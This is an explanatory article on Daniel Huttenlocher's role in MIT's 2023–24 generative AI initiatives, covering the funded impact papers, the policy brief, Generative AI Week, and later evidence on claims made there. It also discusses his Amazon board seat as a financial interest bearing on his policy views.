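# Daniel Huttenlocher and MIT's generative AI initiatives of 2023 and 2024

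## Huttenlocher, MIT's college of computing and the arrival of ChatGPT

Daniel Huttenlocher is a computer scientist and the first dean of the Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had been dean since August 2019 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and MIT began working out a response, and he has remained in the post. Over the next year and a half, MIT funded two rounds of short faculty papers on generative AI, held a week of public symposia and published briefs on how the United States might govern the technology. Huttenlocher helped choose the papers and co-wrote the main brief, while MIT's president and provost initiated much of the other work.

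### Generative AI and ChatGPT

Generative AI refers to machine-learning models that produce new text, images, code or sound resembling the data they learned from. Most earlier commercial machine learning classified existing data, for example by flagging a card payment as probable fraud or matching a face to a name. The methods differ by medium. The best-known image generators of 2022 started from random noise and removed it over many steps until a picture fitting the request remained.

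Generative models of text, known as large language models, work differently. They write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment, called a token. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, based on all the text so far. The software picks one, generally with some randomness but favoring likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. An answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of these steps. In symbols, the model supplies p(next token | all tokens so far), and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these terms, one per token.

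The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model passages from an enormous collection of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The model learns grammar, many facts and the conventions of everything from sonnets to computer code. Developers then train chatbots further by having people write or rank sample answers and adjusting the model toward the kind people preferred.

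The basic loop doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Given the words "The last ferry leaves at", a model will supply a plausible time whether or not it has ever been given the timetable. This is a large part of why these systems can be fluent and wrong at the same time.

Researchers had built language models for years, and from 2020 programmers could apply for access to GPT-3, a model made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. But most of the public had never used one. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free web page, where anyone could type a request in ordinary language, get back a cover letter, a summary, working code or a passable school essay, and then ask for changes. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, first to paying subscribers and developers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam on which the previous model had scored near the bottom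 tenth of test takers.

MIT published a profile of Huttenlocher, *Ushering in a new era of computing* (de Wolff, 2022), on the day ChatGPT came out. The profile reported his view that computing had begun to change how people solve problems in nearly every industry and academic field, but it did not mention chatbots or generative AI. Less than eight months later, MIT's president wrote to the faculty about generative AI.

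### How MIT is organized

MIT has a president, a provost, five schools and one college. Sally Kornbluth became president in 2023 and still holds the office, according to MIT News' *MIT welcomes David Siegel SM ’86, PhD ’91* (2026). The provost reports to her. MIT's *Provost* page from the period describes the provost as the chief academic and budget officer, who oversees the deans and directs the annual budget process for academic units. Cynthia Barnhart held the job from 2022 to 2025 and, as provost, co-signed the letters that offered the faculty money for papers. Her successor, according to The Tech's *Chandrakasan named provost* (2025), was Anantha Chandrakasan, who had been dean of engineering during the events described here.

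MIT's five schools cover architecture and planning; engineering; the humanities, arts and social sciences; management; and science. Each school has a dean, as does the college of computing. All six report to the provost, according to the MIT Office of the Provost's *People* page.

The college is by far the youngest of the six. MIT announced it in October 2018 as a $1 billion commitment and named it after a financier whose gift helped to found it. *A conversation with the new computing dean* (Taylor, 2020) lists three founding objectives: to support the growth of computer science and AI, to help computing and other disciplines work together, and to address the social and ethical responsibilities of computing. The third is the most relevant here because it gave the college a standing reason to deal with the public consequences of a technology like ChatGPT.

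Huttenlocher had described the job in much the same terms before he started. Interviewed for *Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean*, a February 2019 article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he said that part of his role was to keep the college focused on societal questions, though he called how to do that "a much bigger conversation." He also pointed to a tension between the first two aims, since a computer science department has to keep the depth its peers judge it by, while the rest of the university wants computing spread across every field. He compared computing's future to that of mathematics, which many disciplines teach in their own way, and did not expect computing to absorb the other departments, as some feared.

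MIT promised the college 50 new faculty positions, half in computer science and AI and half shared with departments in other fields. By November 2022, de Wolff reported, the college had hired 25 people, about half a dozen of them into shared positions, so the computing positions were evidently filling faster than the shared ones. A program called Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing had also worked with instructors to add social and ethical questions to existing subjects, which enrolled more than 2,100 students in 2021.

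Huttenlocher shares much of his authority as dean. MIT's organization chart places the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory under him alone. But the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, which Taylor called MIT's largest academic department, and the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society both report to him and the dean of engineering. He shares the Operations Research Center with the dean of the management school. An outside council also reviews the college's progress for the provost and advises the dean, according to the MIT Office of the Provost's *Areas of Oversight and Collaboration*.

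Huttenlocher does not draw up the curriculum either. When he spoke to Taylor about new classes, majors and minors, he said that "the dean doesn't plan those things"; he tries to build structures that get the right people working together on them. He has no authority over the other schools' professors, who wrote many of the papers that MIT went on to fund. University-wide programs can also sit outside the college. For example, the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, a later initiative, belongs to the Office of Innovation and Strategy.

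### Huttenlocher's career

Huttenlocher double-majored in computing and experimental psychology at the University of Michigan, then came to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as a graduate student. He wrote his master's thesis on speech recognition in 1984 and earned his doctorate in 1988 in computer vision, the branch of AI that aims to get machines to recognize what is in an image. He told Taylor that he had always been interested in how machines can directly perceive the world around them.

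MIT News' *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing* outlines his earlier career. He joined the Cornell computer science faculty in 1988 and stayed for three decades, holding a second job for much of that time. He was a scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) for 12 years, then left PARC in 2000 to co-found Intelligent Markets, a financial technology company, and stayed involved for six years. His research covered algorithms, social media and computer vision, and he won the Longuet-Higgins award for his computer vision work in 2010.

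He gradually took on more administrative work. He chaired the task force behind Cornell's interdisciplinary computing faculty in 1998 and became that faculty's dean in 2009. In 2012 Cornell made him founding dean of Cornell Tech, a new graduate school in New York City that combines technology with business, law and design. Cornell and the Technion, an Israeli university, had won the right to build it in a competition launched by Mayor Michael Bloomberg. MIT was therefore hiring someone who had already built the kind of institution it wanted. He also joined the board of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, in 2010 and chaired it from 2018 to 2022.

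His published research is mostly about images, algorithms and online behavior, so he speaks on language models more as an experienced computer scientist and administrator than as a specialist. He had written about AI and society before ChatGPT, most visibly in *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

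### The seat on Amazon's board

Huttenlocher has been a director of Amazon since September 2016, three years before he became dean. This is relevant to weighing his views on AI policy because Amazon sells AI. Its cloud service Bedrock offers customers more than 50 models, some of them Amazon's own, according to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026). Many are general-purpose systems, which, like GPT-4, are not built for one stated use. Rules for such systems would directly affect the company's business.

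Amazon pays its directors in stock, not cash. In September 2025 it granted Huttenlocher 4,695 share units, which it valued at $1,095,757 on that date. They vest in equal parts in November of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and their eventual value depends on the share price. His financial interest in Amazon predates this grant. He had been a director for seven years when he co-wrote a brief on how the United States should govern AI.

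A few facts lessen the concern about Huttenlocher's financial interest in Amazon, but not by much. Amazon's board classes him as independent under Nasdaq rules, but Nasdaq's test concerns a director's independence from the company, not whether he has a stake in the laws that govern it. He chairs the board's Security Committee, which deals with cybersecurity and physical security, and sits on the committee for executive pay and leadership. A third committee, of which he is not a member, oversees responsible AI development, but the full board keeps overall responsibility for risk. His two jobs also overlap at MIT, where the programs under him as dean include an MIT-Amazon Science Hub. A financial interest is a reason to read an argument closely, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

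Huttenlocher is still dean as of late 2026. In September, Diehl (2026), in *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing launches pilot to help educators teach AI*, identified him as dean and holder of the Panasonic professorship, though MIT's official biography lists an older named chair. In April 2026, Amazon's board nominated him for another year as a director, one of eleven nominees for eleven seats. He has also been a director of the glassmaker Corning since 2015.

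### The main steps, July 2023 to March 2024

Huttenlocher's two documented roles in what MIT did next were co-chairing the review of proposals for the funded papers and co-writing the policy brief. He did both with Asu Ozdaglar, deputy dean of the college and head of its largest department.

- **13 July 2023.** President Kornbluth and Provost Barnhart invite MIT's faculty to propose "impact papers," MIT's name for papers of about ten pages that offer a roadmap, policy recommendations or a call for action on generative AI. The letter is Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023), in *Call for proposals*.
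- **18 September 2023.** MIT announces the first 27 grants. A faculty committee had reviewed the proposals, and four professors made the final recommendations: Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar, Caspar Hare and Ron Rivest, as MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications* records.
- **22 September 2023.** The president announces Generative AI Week. Her letter, Kornbluth (2023), in *Listening*, also mentions a policy white paper by MIT faculty and the university's Washington office, without naming its authors.
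- **24 October 2023.** The president and provost issue a second call for papers, in Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023), in *New call for proposals*.
- **November 2023.** Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and David Goldston, of MIT's Washington office, publish the policy brief, *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*.
- **28–30 November 2023.** MIT holds Generative AI Week.
- **28 March 2024.** The president releases the first-round papers as preprints, that is, before formal peer review. In Kornbluth (2024), in *AI Impact Papers*, she thanks Huttenlocher and Ozdaglar for co-chairing the review and award process. On the same day MIT announces 16 second-round grants, which the same faculty committee had chosen, according to MIT News' *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars*.

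## The calls for impact papers and what the papers found

In July 2023 Kornbluth and Barnhart invited MIT's faculty and other principal investigators, the researchers who may lead funded projects, to apply for impact-paper grants with a one-page abstract and a short budget. Each funded team would write a ten-page paper, which MIT Press and the MIT Libraries would publish online. The president and provost wanted the papers to reach companies, other universities, policymakers and the public.

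### Terms, selection and cost

In their July letter, Kornbluth and Barnhart offered up to $100,000 per project and asked for the papers by 15 November. When MIT News announced the winners in September, the limit was $70,000 and the deadline was 15 December. The announcement did not include a reason for the lower limit.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 13 July 2023 | 24 October 2023 |
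| One-page abstract due | 15 August 2023 | 18 December 2023 |
| Grant advertised | $50,000–100,000 | $50,000–70,000 |
| Grant awarded | $50,000–70,000 | $50,000–70,000 |
| Ten-page paper due | 15 November, then 15 December 2023 | 15 May 2024 |
| Proposals received | 75 | 53 |
| Proposals funded | 27 (36%) | 16 (30%) |
| Implied cost (estimate) | $1.35–1.89 million | $0.80–1.12 million |

In the October letter, Kornbluth and Barnhart said the budget was meant to support a team's work on its paper over a full term, which helps explain the size of the sums for ten-page papers. They added design and creativity to the suggested topics, and the second round included papers on AI-generated art, live music and textile engineering based on lace. They barred anyone on a winning first-round team from applying again, but the rule had at least one exception. MIT News' *Second round of seed grants awarded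 to MIT scholars studying the impact* lists Alex Pentland, who co-led two first-round projects, among the leaders of a project.

Nineteen professors from a dozen departments reviewed the first-round proposals. Three of them read each proposal, so each reviewer read about twelve abstracts on average. Four professors then made the final recommendations: Huttenlocher, his deputy Ozdaglar, the philosopher Caspar Hare and the cryptographer Ron Rivest. The Tech's *Kornbluth administration provides seed fund for Artificial Intelligence research* reported that the committee favored work with implications "beyond the technology sphere." This seems to misread MIT News, which had used the phrase to explain why 11 of the 27 winning teams included someone from the humanities, arts and social sciences, not as a criterion.

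Ozdaglar was both a reviewer and an applicant. MIT News lists her among the leaders of two winning first-round projects, one on AI education and one on misinformation. Reviewers usually step aside from judging their own proposals, but the announcement doesn't mention whether she did. Huttenlocher, Hare and Rivest are not listed as project leaders in either round.

The cost figures in the table are estimates, made by multiplying the number of grants by the lowest and highest award. They total $2.15–3.01 million for 43 papers, excluding any spending on staff or publishing. Thomas Tull, a member of the engineering dean's advisory council, contributed part of the money for both rounds, but neither announcement includes the amount. Tull said he wanted to support a meaningful public discussion of a technology that had already attracted "endless speculation."

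Huttenlocher described a more modest goal than the president and provost had. He told MIT News that the goal was to "spearhead further exciting work" on what new kinds of AI would mean for society and on the best ways of building and using them. He also hoped to encourage new collaborations across MIT. A paper could meet that goal by starting a line of research, even if it didn't settle any questions. Kornbluth and Barnhart had asked for road maps and policy recommendations that outsiders could use, which are harder to produce in ten pages and three months.

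### The preprints of March 2024

Kornbluth released the first-round papers on 28 March 2024, calling it an "unusual step" to share them so early. Selected MIT experts had read the papers, but none had gone through formal peer review, in which independent specialists check a paper for errors before a journal publishes it. The second round was running late, as applicants were to hear by 19 January but Kornbluth wrote in late March that the 16 winners had just been chosen. At least one of the winners' papers, *Visual Artists, Technological Shock, and Generative AI* (Jones, Gupta and Ritchie, 2024), joined the first-round papers in the online collection that August.

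MIT had funded 27 first-round projects, but the collection contains 25 papers according to both Brown, in *Accelerated research about generative AI from MIT Sloan*, and The Tech. Neither explains the difference, which could be due to late papers, withdrawals or mergers.

The papers differ widely in the evidence they offer. Brown summarizes ten papers with authors from MIT's management school and describes only one, on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, as a field experiment. Another draws on interviews with manufacturing experts, one summarizes existing research on inequality, and several propose frameworks or standards. A proposed standard can be sensible without data, but the proposal alone can't show whether it would work. The papers on Copilot, the climate and schools illustrate this range.

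### GitHub Copilot and software developers

Tobias Salz and Mert Demirer, both economists at MIT, studied whether software developers get more done with Copilot, which suggests code as they type. They and their co-authors had unusually good data, because Microsoft and Accenture, a consulting firm, had each given the tool to a random group of developers and withheld it from the rest. The companies designed these trials for their own purposes and shared the results. Microsoft's trial began in September 2022, ten months before MIT's first call, so MIT's grant can't have paid to set it up.

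The main measure was the pull request, a batch of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The March 2024 preprint, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered 1,974 developers. Those with Copilot completed 13% to 22% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 8% to 9% more at Accenture, depending on the statistical method. The researchers called this evidence "suggestive." The estimates were imprecise and reached statistical significance only when the analysis gave more weight to periods in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

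*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the study, shows that they had good reason to be careful. Microsoft invited about half of its 1,746 participants by email to use Copilot, and only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. By April the developers without access were asking for it, and Microsoft ended the trial early. The two groups' use of Copilot had differed substantially for only a couple of months.

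Simply comparing users with non-users would not have solved the problem, since the developers who try a new tool may be more productive anyway. The researchers relied on the random invitation instead. In simplified form, they calculated:

effect of using Copilot = (output of invited group − output of control group) ÷ (share using it in invited group − share using it in control group)

Suppose the invited developers finished 4% more work and their rate of Copilot use was 40 percentage points higher. The implied gain from using Copilot is then 4% ÷ 0.40, or 10%. This estimate applies only to developers who tried the tool because they were invited, and they may not be typical. The full analysis also adjusted for each developer's usual output and for differences between weeks, such as holidays.

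By June 2025 Cui and colleagues had added a trial at a third company, a large electronics manufacturer that they do not name.

| Trial | Developers enrolled | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined (4,867 analyzed) | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

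People usually quote the combined figure, but its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 6% to 46%. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that Copilot helped than that it helped by a quarter. The average gives more weight to more precise trials, and Microsoft's trial has nearly two-thirds of the weight. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and employs two of the six authors. This commercial interest could have biased the result, though random assignment limits how much.

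Layoffs affecting 42% of participants ended another trial at Accenture. Its estimated effect on pull requests was negative but very imprecise, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21%. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of each developer's work after Copilot was introduced, but code at Accenture compiled successfully less often. Newer and more junior employees at Microsoft gained the most.

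*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* has since passed peer review and been accepted by *Management Science*, a leading business journal. In the paper, Demirer and Salz thank MIT's generative AI initiative for funding. Of the three studies, this one has the clearest link between a seed grant and peer-reviewed research.

Later work complicates the finding, because the effect seems to depend heavily on who is working and which tool they use. In early 2025, METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, asked experienced open-source programmers to work on their own projects with and without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with it. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Many developers in the repeat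 study refused to work without AI or held back the tasks they most wanted it for, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

The other complication is that a pull request is only a step toward finished software. Demirer returned to this question with Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that autocomplete tools like the early Copilot raised coding activity by 40%, and that autonomous agents brought the cumulative gain to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, app store downloads did not rise correspondingly either.

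Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found much the same in different data, from 718 companies. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but the companies did not complete significantly more projects. Code review seems to have been the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Neither study randomized who got the tools, so both are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Copilot trials, but their measures are closer to what a company or its customers want. The Copilot paper's result probably holds for the tool and the measure it used, but it doesn't show a 26% gain in useful software.

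### Data centers and the climate

In *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (2024), Bashir, Donti and colleagues addressed the broader question of how society should judge whether generative AI's benefits justify its environmental harm. They based their argument on other people's research. Elsa Olivetti, a materials scientist, was the paper's senior author.

They begin with data centers' electricity use. Worldwide, it rose only from an estimated 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 to 204 TWh in 2018, even though capacity grew sixfold, because the equipment became much more efficient. The figure for 2022 was 460 TWh. For 2026, the International Energy Agency forecast between 620 and 1,050 TWh, with a central estimate of just over 800 TWh. In North America, the data center capacity under construction roughly doubled during 2023, to 5,341 megawatts.

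The jump to 460 TWh came before ChatGPT had been public for more than a month, so it can't reflect the chatbot boom. Part of it also comes from the agency including cryptocurrency mining in its figure. Bashir and colleagues note that estimates of past use vary widely. The numbers establish that data centers' demand for power was large and growing, but not how much of it came from generative AI.

The paper's main argument is that better efficiency will not solve the problem by itself. When each query takes less energy it also costs less, and people may then make so many more queries that total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the nineteenth century. This could happen, but in the paper's own figures for 2010 to 2018, efficiency gains almost canceled out the growth in demand. Whether they do so again depends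 on how fast demand rises, which the paper does not model.

They propose a comparison of benefits and costs for each use of generative AI, adapted from life cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. An analyst would:

1. choose a unit to compare, such as one answered search query, and decide which effects to count;
2. describe what people did before generative AI, along with several scenarios for its use;
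3. collect data on energy, water, materials and emissions, separating the training of a model from its everyday use.

The paper sketches how this would work by comparing an imaginary AI search engine with an ordinary web search. The AI's answer might use more energy but save the user several further searches, so a fair comparison has to consider the quality of the answer as well as the electricity. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and describes a complete framework as beyond its scope. Companies hold much of the data needed to complete one, which is a large obstacle for outsiders.

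Newer figures affect the electricity forecast more than the framework. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024. Unlike the earlier series, this estimate excludes cryptocurrency, so the two are not directly comparable. It still makes the upper end of the forecast for 2026 look unlikely, though the concern about growing demand has held up better. Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet.

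### Generative AI in schools

Hal Abelson, Cynthia Breazeal, Eric Klopfer and Justin Reich wrote about what schools should do with a tool that can complete students' homework. In their abstract, they describe teachers' reactions as ranging from enthusiasm to bitterness, with most people somewhere between and nearly everyone scrambling to adapt. The abstract reports no experiment and no figures on learning. It also contains a slip of the kind formal review is meant to catch, stating that ChatGPT was at first open only to subscribers when anyone could sign up free from the day it launched.

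*K–12 education in the era of generative AI*, an article by Nadis based on interviews with the researchers, presents their advice more clearly. Klopfer thought schools had worried too much about cheating and should teach students to use tools that the rest of the world already has. Reich said that bans don't work well because students find ways around them, but he did not favor unrestricted use. Teachers often keep calculators out of the classroom until children can do arithmetic, and he wanted similar care with writing, since composing an essay is partly how students learn to think. Abelson gave a more hopeful example, a program called Aptly that builds a phone app from a spoken description.

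Later research supports the caution about AI in schools more clearly than the hope. Stanford SCALE, an education research initiative, reviewed the evidence and found that systems that produce complete answers tend to reduce students' mental effort and learning, which is close to what Reich feared. AI seems able to save teachers time on preparation and grading without making their materials worse. But rigorous evidence is still scarce despite more than 800 academic papers, and little of it yet shows that the approach the MIT group favored improves learning overall.

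Reich's later advice reflects this. In Edutopia's *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School* (2025), he urged school leaders to admit what they don't know and try things on a small scale. In July 2024, his three co-authors turned to government policy, publishing a brief on AI in schools with DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues (2024). So the school paper led to further work, as Huttenlocher had hoped, though it tested none of its own recommendations.

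### The Generative AI Impact Consortium

In February 2025, MIT announced a larger program, the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, which it described as "established through MIT's Generative AI Week and impact papers" (MIT, 2025). The consortium funds research on uses of generative AI and brings faculty together with companies. Its six founding members were Analog Devices, Coca-Cola, OpenAI, SK Telecom, Tata Group and TWG Global, and did not include Amazon, on whose board Huttenlocher sits.

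Chandrakasan led the consortium, and Huttenlocher framed its three guiding questions: what people and AI can achieve together, how AI systems and human behavior affect each other, and how research across disciplines can make the technology better and safer. He and Georgia Perakis of the management school co-chaired the deans' group that oversees the consortium, and Huttenlocher's college administers the program.

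The first call drew 180 submissions from nearly 250 faculty members "in the wake of" the impact papers, according to MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*. The consortium funded 55 of them, and its founding companies chose to fund several more. This gave industry a more direct role than it had in 2023, when the faculty committee picked the projects. Companies can supply data and practical problems that professors lack, as Microsoft and Accenture did for the Copilot study. But OpenAI and the other members also have a commercial interest in which questions researchers ask about generative AI.

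## Generative AI Week, November 2023

MIT held Generative AI Week on 28–30 November 2023, while the first 27 teams were still writing their impact papers. In *Inviting you to MIT Generative AI Week*, Kornbluth (2023) told the MIT community that the university had "a special responsibility to help society come to grips" with generative AI. She meant understanding what the technology could do, containing its risks and using it for good. She also wanted the week to showcase MIT's own research and start an open discussion. Those two aims can conflict because people who work with a technology tend to be keen on it, but MIT gave the opening keynote to one of generative AI's best-known skeptics.

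### The program

| Symposium | Time | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the Future | 28 November, all day | Daniela Rus, with Cynthia Breazeal and Sertac Karaman |
| Education | 29 November, morning | Cynthia Breazeal, Christopher Capozzola |
| Health of people and the planet | 29 November, afternoon | Raffaele Ferrari, Polina Golland, Amy Keating, Elsa Olivetti |
| Creativity | 30 November, morning | Dava Newman, John Ochsendorf |
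| Impact on commerce | 30 November, afternoon | Vivek Farias, Simon Johnson |

Rus directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Breazeal, a co-author of the impact paper on schools, was MIT's dean for digital learning, and Karaman ran a laboratory for information and decision systems. Kresge Auditorium sold out for the opening day. The half-day events had limited seats, so applicants ranked the ones they wanted to attend. Organizers recorded the sessions for later release but did not stream them, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT Generative AI Week* (2023).

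The first day mixed research with art. The poet and literature professor Joshua Bennett read a new poem about watching *Star Trek* with his father, and the media artist Refik Anadol gave the afternoon keynote. The day ended with a screening of *Another Body*, a documentary about a college student who finds deepfake pornography of herself online. David Goldston joined the discussion afterwards, according to MIT News' *MIT Generative AI Week fosters dialogue across disciplines* (2023). His policy brief with Huttenlocher and Ozdaglar is dated the same day.

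The health symposium covered molecule design, better climate projections and more efficient transport. At the commerce symposium, the economist Danielle Li spoke about using generative AI to improve workers' skills, and the program also included policymakers, venture capitalists and private equity investors. The creativity symposium was about whether people and AI together could make better decisions than either alone. MIT Media Lab's *MIT Generative AI Week* (2023) lists nine students among its speakers, along with Michael Running Wolf, a software engineer who founded the group Indigenous in AI/ML.

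MIT News' two accounts of the week record no remarks by Huttenlocher, and he is not on the creativity symposium's speaker list.

### Rodney Brooks on overestimating AI

Keynotes and panels show what the speakers thought worth saying, but they don't establish whether the speakers were right. Rodney Brooks made the boldest claims of the opening day, and some of them can now be tested against three years of later progress.

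Brooks is a roboticist who ran CSAIL for a decade and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum. MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?* reports that he began by trying to make ChatGPT less mysterious. He explained that it picks one word at a time, while a person might think in whole phrases. He then showed a sonnet about robots that ChatGPT had written in the style of Shakespeare, next to one of his own. He found the ability impressive, but told the audience that it was not magic and did not mean the model could do anything.

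He said that people who expect generative AI to solve the world's problems and people who expect it only to cause new ones both tend to overestimate it. He called it a conceit to think that the technology would somehow lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said that it would not do so by itself. AGI usually means a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

He worried most about how people would react to the excitement. Researchers might drop decades of good work that was close to a breakthrough. Venture capitalists might chase the highest margins, and a generation of engineers might forget that other kinds of software and AI exist. A field can put too much money and effort into a technology that works, so his argument doesn't require generative AI to be weak. But how much is too much depends on how far the technology can go, so the argument depends partly on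 his prediction about AGI.

Brooks kept to this view in TechCrunch's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI* (2024). In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he compared language models to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters, who, unlike liars, don't have to think they know the truth. Brooks also had a professional stake in other kinds of AI as chief technology officer of the robotics company Robust.AI. To his credit, he publishes his predictions and publicly scores how they turn out, which few commentators do.

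### How Brooks's claims have held up

The record since 2023 counts against the claim that both camps overestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. The public and the "superforecasters," who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. What they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

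Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favors his side of the debate. But he says his own forecasts were too low. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Todd's scoring starts in 2025, so it can't show that Brooks's audience was underestimating AI in November 2023. People can also overrate current chatbots while underrating their successors, and Brooks was talking mostly about overrating current ones.

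The Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in the study of shapes, in papers dated 4 December. MIT News does not report Brooks ruling out such results, but they go far beyond writing a passable sonnet.

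The ability to do great mathematics is not general intelligence, and even optimists tend to place AGI in the future. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). So events have not refuted Brooks's prediction, and whether they could depends on what he meant by "by itself."

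Todd attributes recent progress to four things, only the first of which closely matches the system that Brooks described:

- **Pretraining** is the initial training in next-token prediction.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high score, such as code that passes its tests.
- **Test-time compute** is the extra calculation a model does while answering, often by working through a problem at length first.
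- **Agent scaffolding** is ordinary software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and carry on through many steps.

If "generative AI" means only a model trained to continue text, Brooks looks right so far. Developers found that they needed much more than that, and they still haven't built a system that people agree is AGI. This narrow definition is probably the fairer reading of his words, given how he explained ChatGPT. But the line between such models and others was already blurry, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train ChatGPT before its release.

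The claim also matters much less on the narrow reading. People in 2023 wanted to know whether the line of work behind ChatGPT might lead to AGI, and most of the later additions came from that work. Today's leading systems still write token by token, and most people would call them generative AI. On this broader reading, the prediction looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2023.

One part of the mathematical record does support Brooks, who didn't want engineers to forget the rest of the field. The main Poincaré result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Proof checkers come from an older branch of computer science and apply fixed logical rules rather than predicting text. They let mathematicians trust a long machine-made proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Brooks's fear that researchers would abandon work on the verge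 of success is much harder to check, because we can't know what abandoned work would have produced.

### Snake oil and specifications

On a panel after Brooks's talk, Armando Solar-Lezama, an associate director of CSAIL, warned about companies selling "digital snake oil," meaning products marketed as miraculous that could be very harmful in the long run. The panel also discussed building models that draw on senses such as touch and smell, and the need to work with policymakers.

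His warning is compatible with almost any view of how capable AI will become. A product built on a powerful model can still be useless, and the model's real achievements may make the product's false claims easier to believe. The remedy is to test each product at the job its maker advertises, because a high score in mathematics is little evidence that a tutoring program teaches children anything.

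The physicist Max Tegmark spoke in a later discussion, which Rus moderated. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He said that if people can know that an AI tool will meet the specifications they insist on, then "we no longer have to be afraid of building really powerful ..."

Meeting that condition is difficult and takes at least two steps. Someone has to write a specification that captures what people want, and someone then has to show that the system will always satisfy it. Mathematics is unusually well suited to both, because theorems are stated exactly and a program like Lean can check the proofs. "Give this patient good advice" is much harder to specify precisely. A system could also meet a badly written specification perfectly and still do harm.

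The second part is difficult because, as Brooks had pointed out that morning, researchers don't fully understand how these models work. Engineers can sometimes check each output instead of the model, as they do with proofs, but only where a reliable check exists. Methods for controlling and monitoring general-purpose AI were still imperfect in late 2026. Tegmark's argument is therefore more useful as a research goal than as reassurance about current systems.

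### What the education symposium argued

The education symposium was the first public event in the new building of Huttenlocher's college. Automated summaries of four recorded sessions give a usable outline of the discussion, although they garble several names and often don't identify the speaker.

The speakers in the opening conversation drew on earlier waves of technology, according to Summify's *GenAI + Education Welcome and Fireside Chat*. They borrowed a distinction from Seymour Papert, an MIT pioneer of computing for children. An "instructionist" uses computers to deliver lessons efficiently, while a "constructionist" has students learn by using computers to make things. Generative AI could serve either approach, but the speakers were concerned that educational software still mostly reinforced traditional teaching. They also argued that people learn mainly through other people, and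 that new technology often fails when a school leaves its curriculum, schedule and teacher training unchanged.

Their most useful idea was to describe cheating as "bypassing useful cognition." A teacher then has to decide whether the step a student skips is one the student needs to practice. Translation software may be harmless in a history class but defeat the purpose of a French assignment. Teachers can therefore set different rules for different tasks instead of banning or welcoming the technology in general.

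In the session on teaching, instructors described requiring students to use AI for assignments such as cover letters and then to evaluate what it produced, according to Summify's *GenAI + Education Reinvent Teaching*. Strong writers often got better text out of the AI. This was an early classroom impression and was not tested in a controlled comparison, but if it holds, students will still need to learn to write before they can use these tools well.

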